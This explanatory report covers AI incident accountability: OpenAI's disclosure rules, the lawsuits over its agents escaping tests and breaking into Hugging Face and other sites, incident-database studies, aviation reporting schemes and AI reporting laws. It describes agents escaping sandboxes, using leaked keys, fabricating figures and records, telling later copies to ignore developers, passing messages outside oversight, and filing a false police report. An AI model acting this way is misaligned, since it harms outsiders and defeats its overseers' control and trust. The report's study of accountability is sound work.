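Members of a US Senate homeland security subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, as his office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

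### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself rules for disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning cases in which its models fail to follow human values and safety goals. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks:

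- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI promises to publish within twelve.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication will take longer. OpenAI expects this track to cover mostly complex cases that involve other organisations.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

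The deadlines improve on the postmortems that Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI published in 2025, which promised fixes without dates. But OpenAI's own teams decide what qualifies, and its own executives hear the appeal. An employee worried about monitoring could have to appeal to the same people who, according to The New York Times, let the tests go ahead before the intrusion despite a warning about monitoring.

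The rules are also slowest for the failures that matter most to outsiders. A report of a model cheating during training could appear on OpenAI's website in just over a week, while a break-in at another company would probably go on the longest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. Some delay is sensible because publishing the details before the victim has repaired its systems could help other attackers. Setting a fixed deadline for the first notice and publishing the technical details later would avoid most of that risk.

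OpenAI published six cases along with the rules. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six cases of its models hiding mistakes* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model looking for companies' earnings searched public code for leaked access keys, used one it found, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. In another, a model writing summaries for its own later use added instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Some of the models also used an internal software store as a message board, much as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did.

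The rules have already produced some useful disclosure, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these cases themselves. But the disclosure came late. OpenAI published the earliest events, from the previous October, about eleven months after they happened. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and that he hoped its approach would inform future regulation.

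### The first lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but is not asking for damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. This is a weaker basis for suing than Hugging Face would have, because the agents did not attack LASST.

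Much of the complaint's evidence comes from accounts that OpenAI published or allowed. The complaint quotes OpenAI's description of the test and criticises the company for running it without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, a fact OpenAI had itself disclosed. It also gives the same numbers of agents as Wijk and colleagues do, and they could do their work only because OpenAI had given them access.

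*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also cited a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to treat cyber defence as an urgent priority. In LASST's view, OpenAI was leaving other people to deal with the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, so it must show what people at the company knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI's August report partly supports this. It shows that staff had seen agents reach the internet and use the message board weeks earlier, but not that anyone expected the agents to break into another company. A lawsuit could let LASST obtain internal messages, which might show more.

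An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion a serious incident to which the company had responded, and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's ban on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted in 2025 as AB 316. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

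Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records while its developer is testing it. Section 1714.46 bars the developer from arguing that the agent chose to delete the records against its instructions and that nobody at the company therefore caused the loss. To hold the developer liable, the hospital still has to prove its case, and the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused the loss, or that the hospital was partly at fault.

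The law targets one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified, the habit of blaming the computer as if it had made a choice. But it would be of limited help to LASST. OpenAI could probably still make some version of its argument that the intrusion resulted from a rare combination of events, because that argument concerns what the company could have foreseen, not whether the agents acted alone. The law also doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do.

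### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

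California uses some of OpenAI's publications as evidence of what happened. For example, its complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had described both the early signs and the loss of an internal service in its August report.

California also argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not build the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

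If admissions in an incident report become evidence, the company has a reason to admit less next time. Lawsuits over broken promises give it a reason to keep its promises, which is what accountability should achieve, though it could also just promise less. A state could treat the list of fixes in a postmortem as a promise too, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague list without dates. Most AI companies already publish lists like that, so their lists may not get much vaguer.

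The complaint poorly describes how OpenAI discovered the attack. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the cyberattack, days later. Hugging Face did announce the intrusion first, but in OpenAI's timeline, an internal alert led its staff to the agents.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found two defendants liable for 80 violations each, one per incident, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far higher. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would still probably matter more to the company, and would do more to prevent another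 intrusion.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Other companies' agents have indeed misbehaved, but that does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own published policy.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

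The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. But Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28, and Mills describes all 80 as undisclosed, although OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

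It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The complaint's introduction counts 80 incidents without defining a loss of control or separating serious cases from minor ones. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hundreds of agents but is usually counted once. OpenAI's September reports treated 27 altered summaries as one case (the number of public incidents is also 27, seemingly by coincidence) and two data uploads made three months apart as another. The gap between the 80 incidents and the 27 public ones is smaller than it looks if some published reports cover several of the 80, but it could be larger if the 27 include cases of models merely hiding mistakes.

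Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) also points out that the 80 incidents were not necessarily successful attacks on outsiders. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had also privately warned dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems. An affected organisation may therefore know about an incident that is missing from OpenAI's website. That may reassure the organisation more than its staff, since the state alleges that in some cases agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

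Even with these allowances, the gap is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI said it would favour transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain, so an incident being minor is a weak reason to leave it out. Two months passed between the new rules and the lawsuit, far longer than either of the faster tracks allows. Some cases may have been on the slow track, fallen outside OpenAI's definition of misalignment, or happened before the rules existed. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many cases were on each track and how many it had decided not to disclose.

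According to the complaint, OpenAI found some of the attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, and third parties found others. Stanciuc lists several of the places involved: RubyGems, a store of shared software; Australian government websites; a German site called DseWiki; and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The two wiki cases illustrate that a company's list of its own failures depends on what it notices. A wiki's volunteers can see strange edits in its public history, but a private company may not know that an agent has copied its files.

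### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Lotz wrote that by late September, reports described tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving, and that leading AI companies were investigating them. Most were unconfirmed, so the total reflects how widely the companies were searching more than how often agents had caused harm.

On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing some of the reported incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes two involving Anthropic's models. In one, a model sent Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder. In the other, Claude got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data. The complaint's examples involving OpenAI include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's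 digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

The non-profits cite news articles for all four examples. LASST had used OpenAI's long report for its case, but its founder, Tyler Whitmer, who is also one of the lawyers in this suit, did not need a company postmortem to accuse Anthropic. A company that publishes nothing may therefore still be sued once its agents have affected outsiders, particularly a police force or government willing to talk to reporters. Publishing nothing protects a company better when only its own staff know what happened.

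### Who the lawsuits name

| Plaintiff | Named defendants | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, 29 September | OpenAI | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits, 12 November | Five AI companies | A halt to training and deploying AI models |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Changes to OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties |

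So far, California and the four non-profits have named only companies as defendants, and press reports of LASST's suit mention no individual defendants. California also sued "Does 1-100", which lets it add people or companies later, as the Raine family did. Whitmer told Lotz that he wanted the law to connect the harm done by agents to "a responsible human" or a company.

Lawsuits sometimes name individuals as well as companies. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT and named Altman as a defendant. OpenAI has not said who approved restarting the tests on 7 July, so a plaintiff suing over the intrusion would have to guess which individual to name.

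### Whether the lawsuits have changed disclosure

The figure of 80 is the clearest sign that legal pressure has increased disclosure. OpenAI gave it to investigators, and the public learned it from the complaint. But California got few details to go with it. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

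That is one side's description, and California sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena. If it is accurate, OpenAI has so far told the public more in its voluntary report than it has told the state under subpoena. This strengthens the case for protecting voluntary disclosure, because compelled disclosure can be slow and a company with good lawyers can resist it. A court could still order OpenAI to produce much more, including who made the decisions that its report does not attribute to anyone.

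So far, little evidence suggests that the lawsuits have made OpenAI more secretive. Mills reported that on the day California sued, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release. The safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed feared that it would reduce outsiders' access, and the announcement is some evidence against that. How strong that evidence is depends largely on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without OpenAI's approval, which Wijk and colleagues could not do.

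No one can yet separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effects of other events at the time. In September alone, California announced its investigation, journalists reported more incidents, and OpenAI adopted its disclosure rules. OpenAI may have acted to avoid legal trouble, to influence future regulation, or because its staff thought it was right. Comparing it with similar companies that hadn't been sued would help, but the non-profits sued most of the obvious candidates in November.

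OpenAI's next report on a serious intrusion will be a better test of how the lawsuits affect what it discloses. Its lawyers would now most want to cut the August report's passages about early warnings, since California's claim that the company ignored signs of trouble closely matches them. If the next report describes the agents in just as much detail but leaves out what staff knew beforehand, the lawsuits will be a major reason.

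## How often anyone answers for AI harm: evidence from incident databases

Uber, Cruise and OpenAI all faced official investigations after their AI systems caused harm, and reporters followed each case for months. These cases became famous partly because many people demanded answers, so they may not be typical. Several research teams have used public databases of AI failures to count how often anyone responds.

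### A catalogue of news stories

The AI Incident Database is a free public catalogue modelled on the accident databases that helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the total at just over 750 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the database's founder, Sean McGregor, put it at 1,460. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors, and most contributors submit stories they happen to read.

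The NTSB sends its own investigators to a crash, but the database's editors rely on what journalists find out. A harm enters the database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells a person who publishes it, and a contributor then submits the story. Mengesha and colleagues expect an American chatbot that produces something shocking to pass all these steps. They expect the database to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it.

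This probably makes responses look more common than they are, since a company is more likely to comment when a reporter calls. But the database misses companies that quietly fix a fault and pay the people affected.

Entries also vary enormously in scale. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some described one person and others summarised wider reports, and the team estimated that together they covered about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. A percentage of incidents is therefore a poor guide to the percentage of victims.

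### Known companies, few answers

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, along with the 4,743 reports attached to them. The database already listed the developer that built each system and the deployer that put it to use. Two of the researchers sorted the victims into groups such as users, employees and organisations. The team then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a "response", and compared similar incidents that had and had not received one.

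Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% they were the same organisation. Yet only 5% of incidents had a report tagged as a response. Editors meant the tag for public statements by the organisation responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. The others mostly recorded comments that journalists or regulators had obtained, or other people's reactions.

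The standard for a response was not high. In its guidance, the AI Incident Database accepts a Facebook statement about removing accounts used to manipulate people, while noting that Facebook gave no details about preventing a repeat. Richards and colleagues found that the five official statements expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's second post on its sycophantic update, published two months after the researchers collected their data, explained much more.

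The researchers also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, as both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply response rates of about 4% where one organisation did both jobs and 15% where nobody knew who was responsible. But the two rates measure different things, because anonymous scammers don't issue statements and the responses in the second group therefore came from victims, police, lawmakers and others. The counts are also small, at roughly 16 and 14 incidents, and editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so older incidents were less likely to be tagged. A safer conclusion is that a company can often avoid answering for a harm even when its involvement is publicly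 known.

### Public outcry and who was harmed

About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The strongest reaction followed reports in October 2023 that AI-generated nude images of female students had circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised meetings and pressed the school to act. Police investigated but recovered no images. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, the state committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The database holds 21 responses to this case.

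Richards and colleagues think people mobilised because the victims had so little legal recourse. The campaign brought the issue to lawmakers, but it did not get whoever made the images to answer for them. The researchers also noticed that public debate largely ignored the social media companies that let people share deepfakes anonymously.

Serious harm does not always cause an outcry. A Chicago man spent nearly a year in custody before prosecutors dropped the murder case against him for lack of evidence. The case had relied on ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Across the incidents in which a government body used a known developer's system, the researchers found only one response, from Detroit's police, who had changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

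A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its AI systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to make a large technology company respond. They call this evidence tentative, and it rests largely on a comparison of two quite different incidents. The database recorded a response in seven cases where a company had harmed users of its own system. Three of these cases involved legal or regulatory pressure, and the responses in the others were mostly superficial.

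A larger study of company filings also suggests that pressure matters. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers argue that companies disclose what could cost them money, and that harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person a claim.

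The companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. This low rate is less damning because the filings are written for investors, and a single mishap may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. The study excludes privately owned companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at a wider range of responses. They used a different volunteer-run catalogue, the AIAAIC repository, which also draws mainly on the press. From 200 incidents with substantial follow-up, they drew up a list of ten actions grouped under four goals. They then had an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, check all 1,060 incidents for each action. Tested against human coders, it was right 87% of the time about what had happened and 79% of the time about who had acted.

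| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging harm | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) | AI companies, the general public |
| Attributing responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) | Regulators and governments, affected users |
| Providing remedies | 25% | Removals and recalls (11%), penalties (11%), compensation (6%) | AI companies for removals and compensation, regulators for penalties |
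| Enabling systemic change | 20% | Design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), ending a product (4%) | AI companies, except that governments led on laws |

AI companies made public statements in 46% of incidents and paid compensation in 5%. They also made most of the decisions about their products, including 109 of the 112 design changes. Affected users appeared mainly as people who complained or sued.

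The names of the goals make the record look better than it was. "Acknowledging harm" includes denials, such as when Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. "Providing remedies" includes fines, which usually go to a government, so victims received money in far fewer than the 25% of incidents counted under that goal. Many companies say something when a reporter asks, but very few volunteer an explanation, so this study's broad definition of a statement explains most of the gap between its 51% and the 5% of incidents with a tagged response in the other database.

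Some of the lower figures are probably underestimates. Companies often settle privately, as Uber did with Herzberg's family, and many lawsuits were still open when the researchers collected their data. The model's errors also matter most for rare actions. Compensation appeared in only 65 incidents, so a few dozen mistakes would change that figure considerably. Even so, Cruise was an unusual case. It paid penalties, recalled its cars and reportedly compensated the woman it had injured, and each of these outcomes appears in about one in nine incidents or fewer.

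*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on these results. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three databases and had an AI model extract the responses from one article per entry. The model found either no response or no real AI incident in 2,803 entries. Among most of the rest, between 34% and 45% of entries mentioned legal or regulatory action, depending on the database, while only 3% to 4% mentioned denial or avoidance. The researchers warn that the figure for denial or avoidance is probably too low because news articles seldom report a company's silence. They also counted promises as responses without checking whether anyone had kept them.

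### Looking for safeguards in press reports

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, asked whether companies had the safeguards that regulators expect once a system is in use. They selected 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They searched the reports for keywords linked to the European Union's AI Act and data protection law (the GDPR), and to a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

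In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence that the company was monitoring its system after release, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of the incidents serious enough to fall under the Act's reporting rule, 82.9% showed no sign of a report to the authorities. There was too little evidence to judge 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied.

These figures mostly measure what journalists wrote. The AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities, not to the public, so a company could follow the rule and still count among the 82.9%. The EU adopted the Act only in 2024, four years after the earliest incidents in the sample. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove that a company broke the law, but often call it "non-compliance".

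The keyword method may also count actions that did not happen. The team concluded that companies or authorities had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents. Xiao and colleagues found removals or recalls in 11% of their incidents and permanent shutdowns in 4%. The samples differ, but a search for words like "suspension" could easily match uses unrelated to the AI system.

In the study, companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. Of those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers suggest that companies should therefore make internal monitoring their priority. That may be good advice, but this comparison hardly supports it. The test for monitoring was based partly on how an incident came to light, so an incident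 caught by a company's monitoring was almost certain to pass.

The 5% figure is also a poor estimate of how often companies find their own failures. A company that catches a problem early may fix it before any journalist hears of it, so the database will tend to miss the cases where monitoring worked best.

### Why the databases cannot compare blameless and blaming companies

None of these teams recorded whether a company used blameless reviews, and press reports would rarely have included this. Suppose two companies release faulty chatbots and give reporters the same two-sentence apology. One holds a thorough blameless postmortem and repairs the fault, while the other dismisses an engineer and changes nothing. Their database entries would be the same. Discipline is visible only when it makes the news, as when a German magazine fired its editor-in-chief over a fake interview written by AI.

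A published postmortem and a flat denial would both count as statements by those responsible under the categories that Xiao and colleagues used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases mostly hold high-level information, and that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers accountable while companies keep the detailed reports internal.

A proper comparison would need the companies' internal records on how each one treats staff after a failure, how many failures it found and whether similar ones happened again. A regulator or an industry body could collect these records without publishing them, much as patient safety organisations collect confidential analyses from American hospitals.

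One argument for blameless review is that outsiders benefit when employees can speak freely. Outsiders benefit directly only if the company shares what it learns, which companies seldom do voluntarily. Most of the people harmed in the incidents in these databases had no detailed postmortem of any kind to read.

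## Whether protection from punishment leads to more disclosure

Companies seldom volunteer a full explanation of a failure, and employees often keep quiet about their own mistakes too. A simple inequality helps to explain both. Let D be the cost of disclosing a failure, p the chance that someone discovers it anyway, and F the cost if that happens after a silence. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when:

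D < p × F

As an illustration, suppose that disclosing costs 10, the chance of discovery is 0.2, and discovery after a silence costs 40. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so silence is cheaper. Any one of three changes would reverse that:

| Change | D | p × F | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Silence |
| Protection halves the cost of disclosing | 5 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Disclosure |
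| Outside scrutiny makes discovery likelier | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Disclosure |
| A penalty for concealment raises the cost of discovery | 10 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Disclosure |

The inequality leaves out conscience, which sometimes matters more than any of these consequences. RaDonda Vaught told her colleagues the same day that she had given a patient the wrong drug, although she had a lot to lose.

### Employees and companies

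For an employee, D is a reprimand, a lost job or embarrassment in front of colleagues. Protection matters most for near misses, because often only the person who made the mistake knows it happened. If the chance of discovery, p, is 0.01 and D is 10, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 1,000 before the employee was better off disclosing. Few employers could threaten anything that severe, and closer supervision rarely catches a slip that leaves no trace. The practical option is to reduce D to almost zero. Where machines record everything, as the cameras in Uber's test car did, p is close to 1 and protection makes much less difference.

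For a company, D includes lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Some of the money the company loses goes to the people it harmed, so a law that shielded companies from lawsuits in exchange for candour would deprive victims of compensation. Raising p or F avoids this problem. Regulators and prosecutors raised F when they penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

A company that promises not to punish its engineers lowers their D but not its own, so the company has no new reason to tell anyone outside. Protecting employees who go to a regulator does raise the company's p, because managers who know that any of fifty engineers could safely call the attorney general have to assume that a serious failure will come out.

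### Pilots' reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation showed that the different parts of aviation shared little information with one another, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in response.

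The FAA opened its aviation safety reporting programme in April 1975, and within four months it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports. Pilots had less to fear from NASA because, unlike the FAA, it does not punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names and other identifying details from each report and returns the slip with the sender's name, stamped with the date. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

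A pilot who files a report can also escape punishment if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
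- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA tells people not to send it reports of crimes or accidents, and it passes any it receives to the authorities with the sender's name attached. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain is therefore protected, but one who survives a crash is not. This protection is narrower than many people assume when they cite aviation as the model for blameless review.

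NASA has received about two million reports through the programme since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. AOPA says that pilots often file to get the waiver, which is fairly direct evidence that protection affects what people report. However, the waiver helps only pilots who might get caught. It gives a pilot a strong reason to report flying at the wrong height when a controller could see it on radar, but no extra reason to report a mistake that nobody else could have seen. The programme relies on confidentiality and goodwill to get reports of those mistakes.

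The totals do not show how many reports the protection produced, because there was no comparable group of American pilots without it. Other things also increased the number of reports, including growth in air traffic, online forms and an arrangement that lets organisations forward copies of their internal reports. The totals also do not show that reporting prevented crashes. Deaths on American airlines fell dramatically after the 1970s, but in the same decades airlines installed equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft. The reports probably helped, since NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes what it learns, but nobody can say how much.

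### Danish air traffic control

Denmark offers a cleaner comparison because its law changed suddenly. In 2001 its parliament made reporting aviation incidents compulsory. Controllers and pilots who reported within 72 hours could not be punished, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Anyone who broke the confidentiality of a report could be punished.

Peter Nørbjerg described the results in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Reports to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

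The second increase is more convincing because controllers have a fixed standard for how far apart aircraft must be, whereas much of the jump to 900 could consist of trivial events that nobody would have thought to report before. Danish controllers probably did not suddenly become three times worse at keeping aircraft apart, so many such events had probably gone unreported. The change was also too large and abrupt to result from growing air traffic. But Denmark introduced a duty to report and protection from punishment at the same time, so the figures do not show the effect of either one alone. They also do not show that flying became safer, because fatal accidents in Danish airspace were already too rare for a few years' figures to reveal a change.

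### Nurses who discussed their mistakes

Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found a similar pattern without any change in the law. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight nursing teams at two hospitals. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the rates, then observed the teams and interviewed their members. Nurses in the teams with higher rates generally felt able to talk about mistakes, while nurses in some of the other teams expected to get into trouble. Edmondson concluded that the open teams were probably recording more of their errors rather than making more.

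Eight teams are too few to rule out other explanations, and nurses who feel safe may differ in many other ways from those who don't. The study also examined managers' behaviour, not legal immunity, and did not establish that patients on the open teams came to less harm. Its most useful lesson is that a hospital that rewards the wards with the fewest reported errors might be rewarding the ones where nurses are most afraid.

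The evidence from Denmark and Edmondson's hospitals makes it likely that people report more when they have less to fear, but none of it directly shows that more reports led to fewer accidents. To test that, researchers would need a count of dangerous events that did not depend on people's willingness to report them. Radar can count how often aircraft come too close to each other, and AI companies could count dangerous events by automatically monitoring their agents. If staff reports rose while the monitors recorded fewer dangerous events, that would be good evidence that reporting was helping.

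### AI companies' legal duty to report

Four sets of rules now govern reports of serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which New York defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

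| | EU Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four types of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same incidents as California |
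| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Immunity for what a report reveals | None | None | None | None |
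| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law and a promise not to retaliate | Some safety staff | General state employment law |
| Status in December 2026 | Due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay the high-risk rules | Voluntary, but the legal duty behind it is in force | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act's definition of an incident leaves out near misses. California's law covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone, but only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophe is high. New York's version, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety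 Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), requires death or serious injury to more than fifty people or over $1 billion in property damage.

The intrusion into Hugging Face showed how much this leaves out. On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury. The clause about deception is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of some records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But that clause would still apply only if someone concluded that the agents' deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and the state may never hear about the cases the company rules out.

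European reporting rules cover more than California's SB 53. OpenAI reported the incident involving a German wiki under the EU's requirement, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident, so OpenAI did not have to report it to its home state. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

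Late amendments weakened California's SB 53. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they limited some types of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the lower penalty reduces its expected fine per violation from at most $2 million to at most $200,000. OpenAI could easily pay that, so the fine alone is a weak reason to report something that might lead to a lawsuit costing much more.

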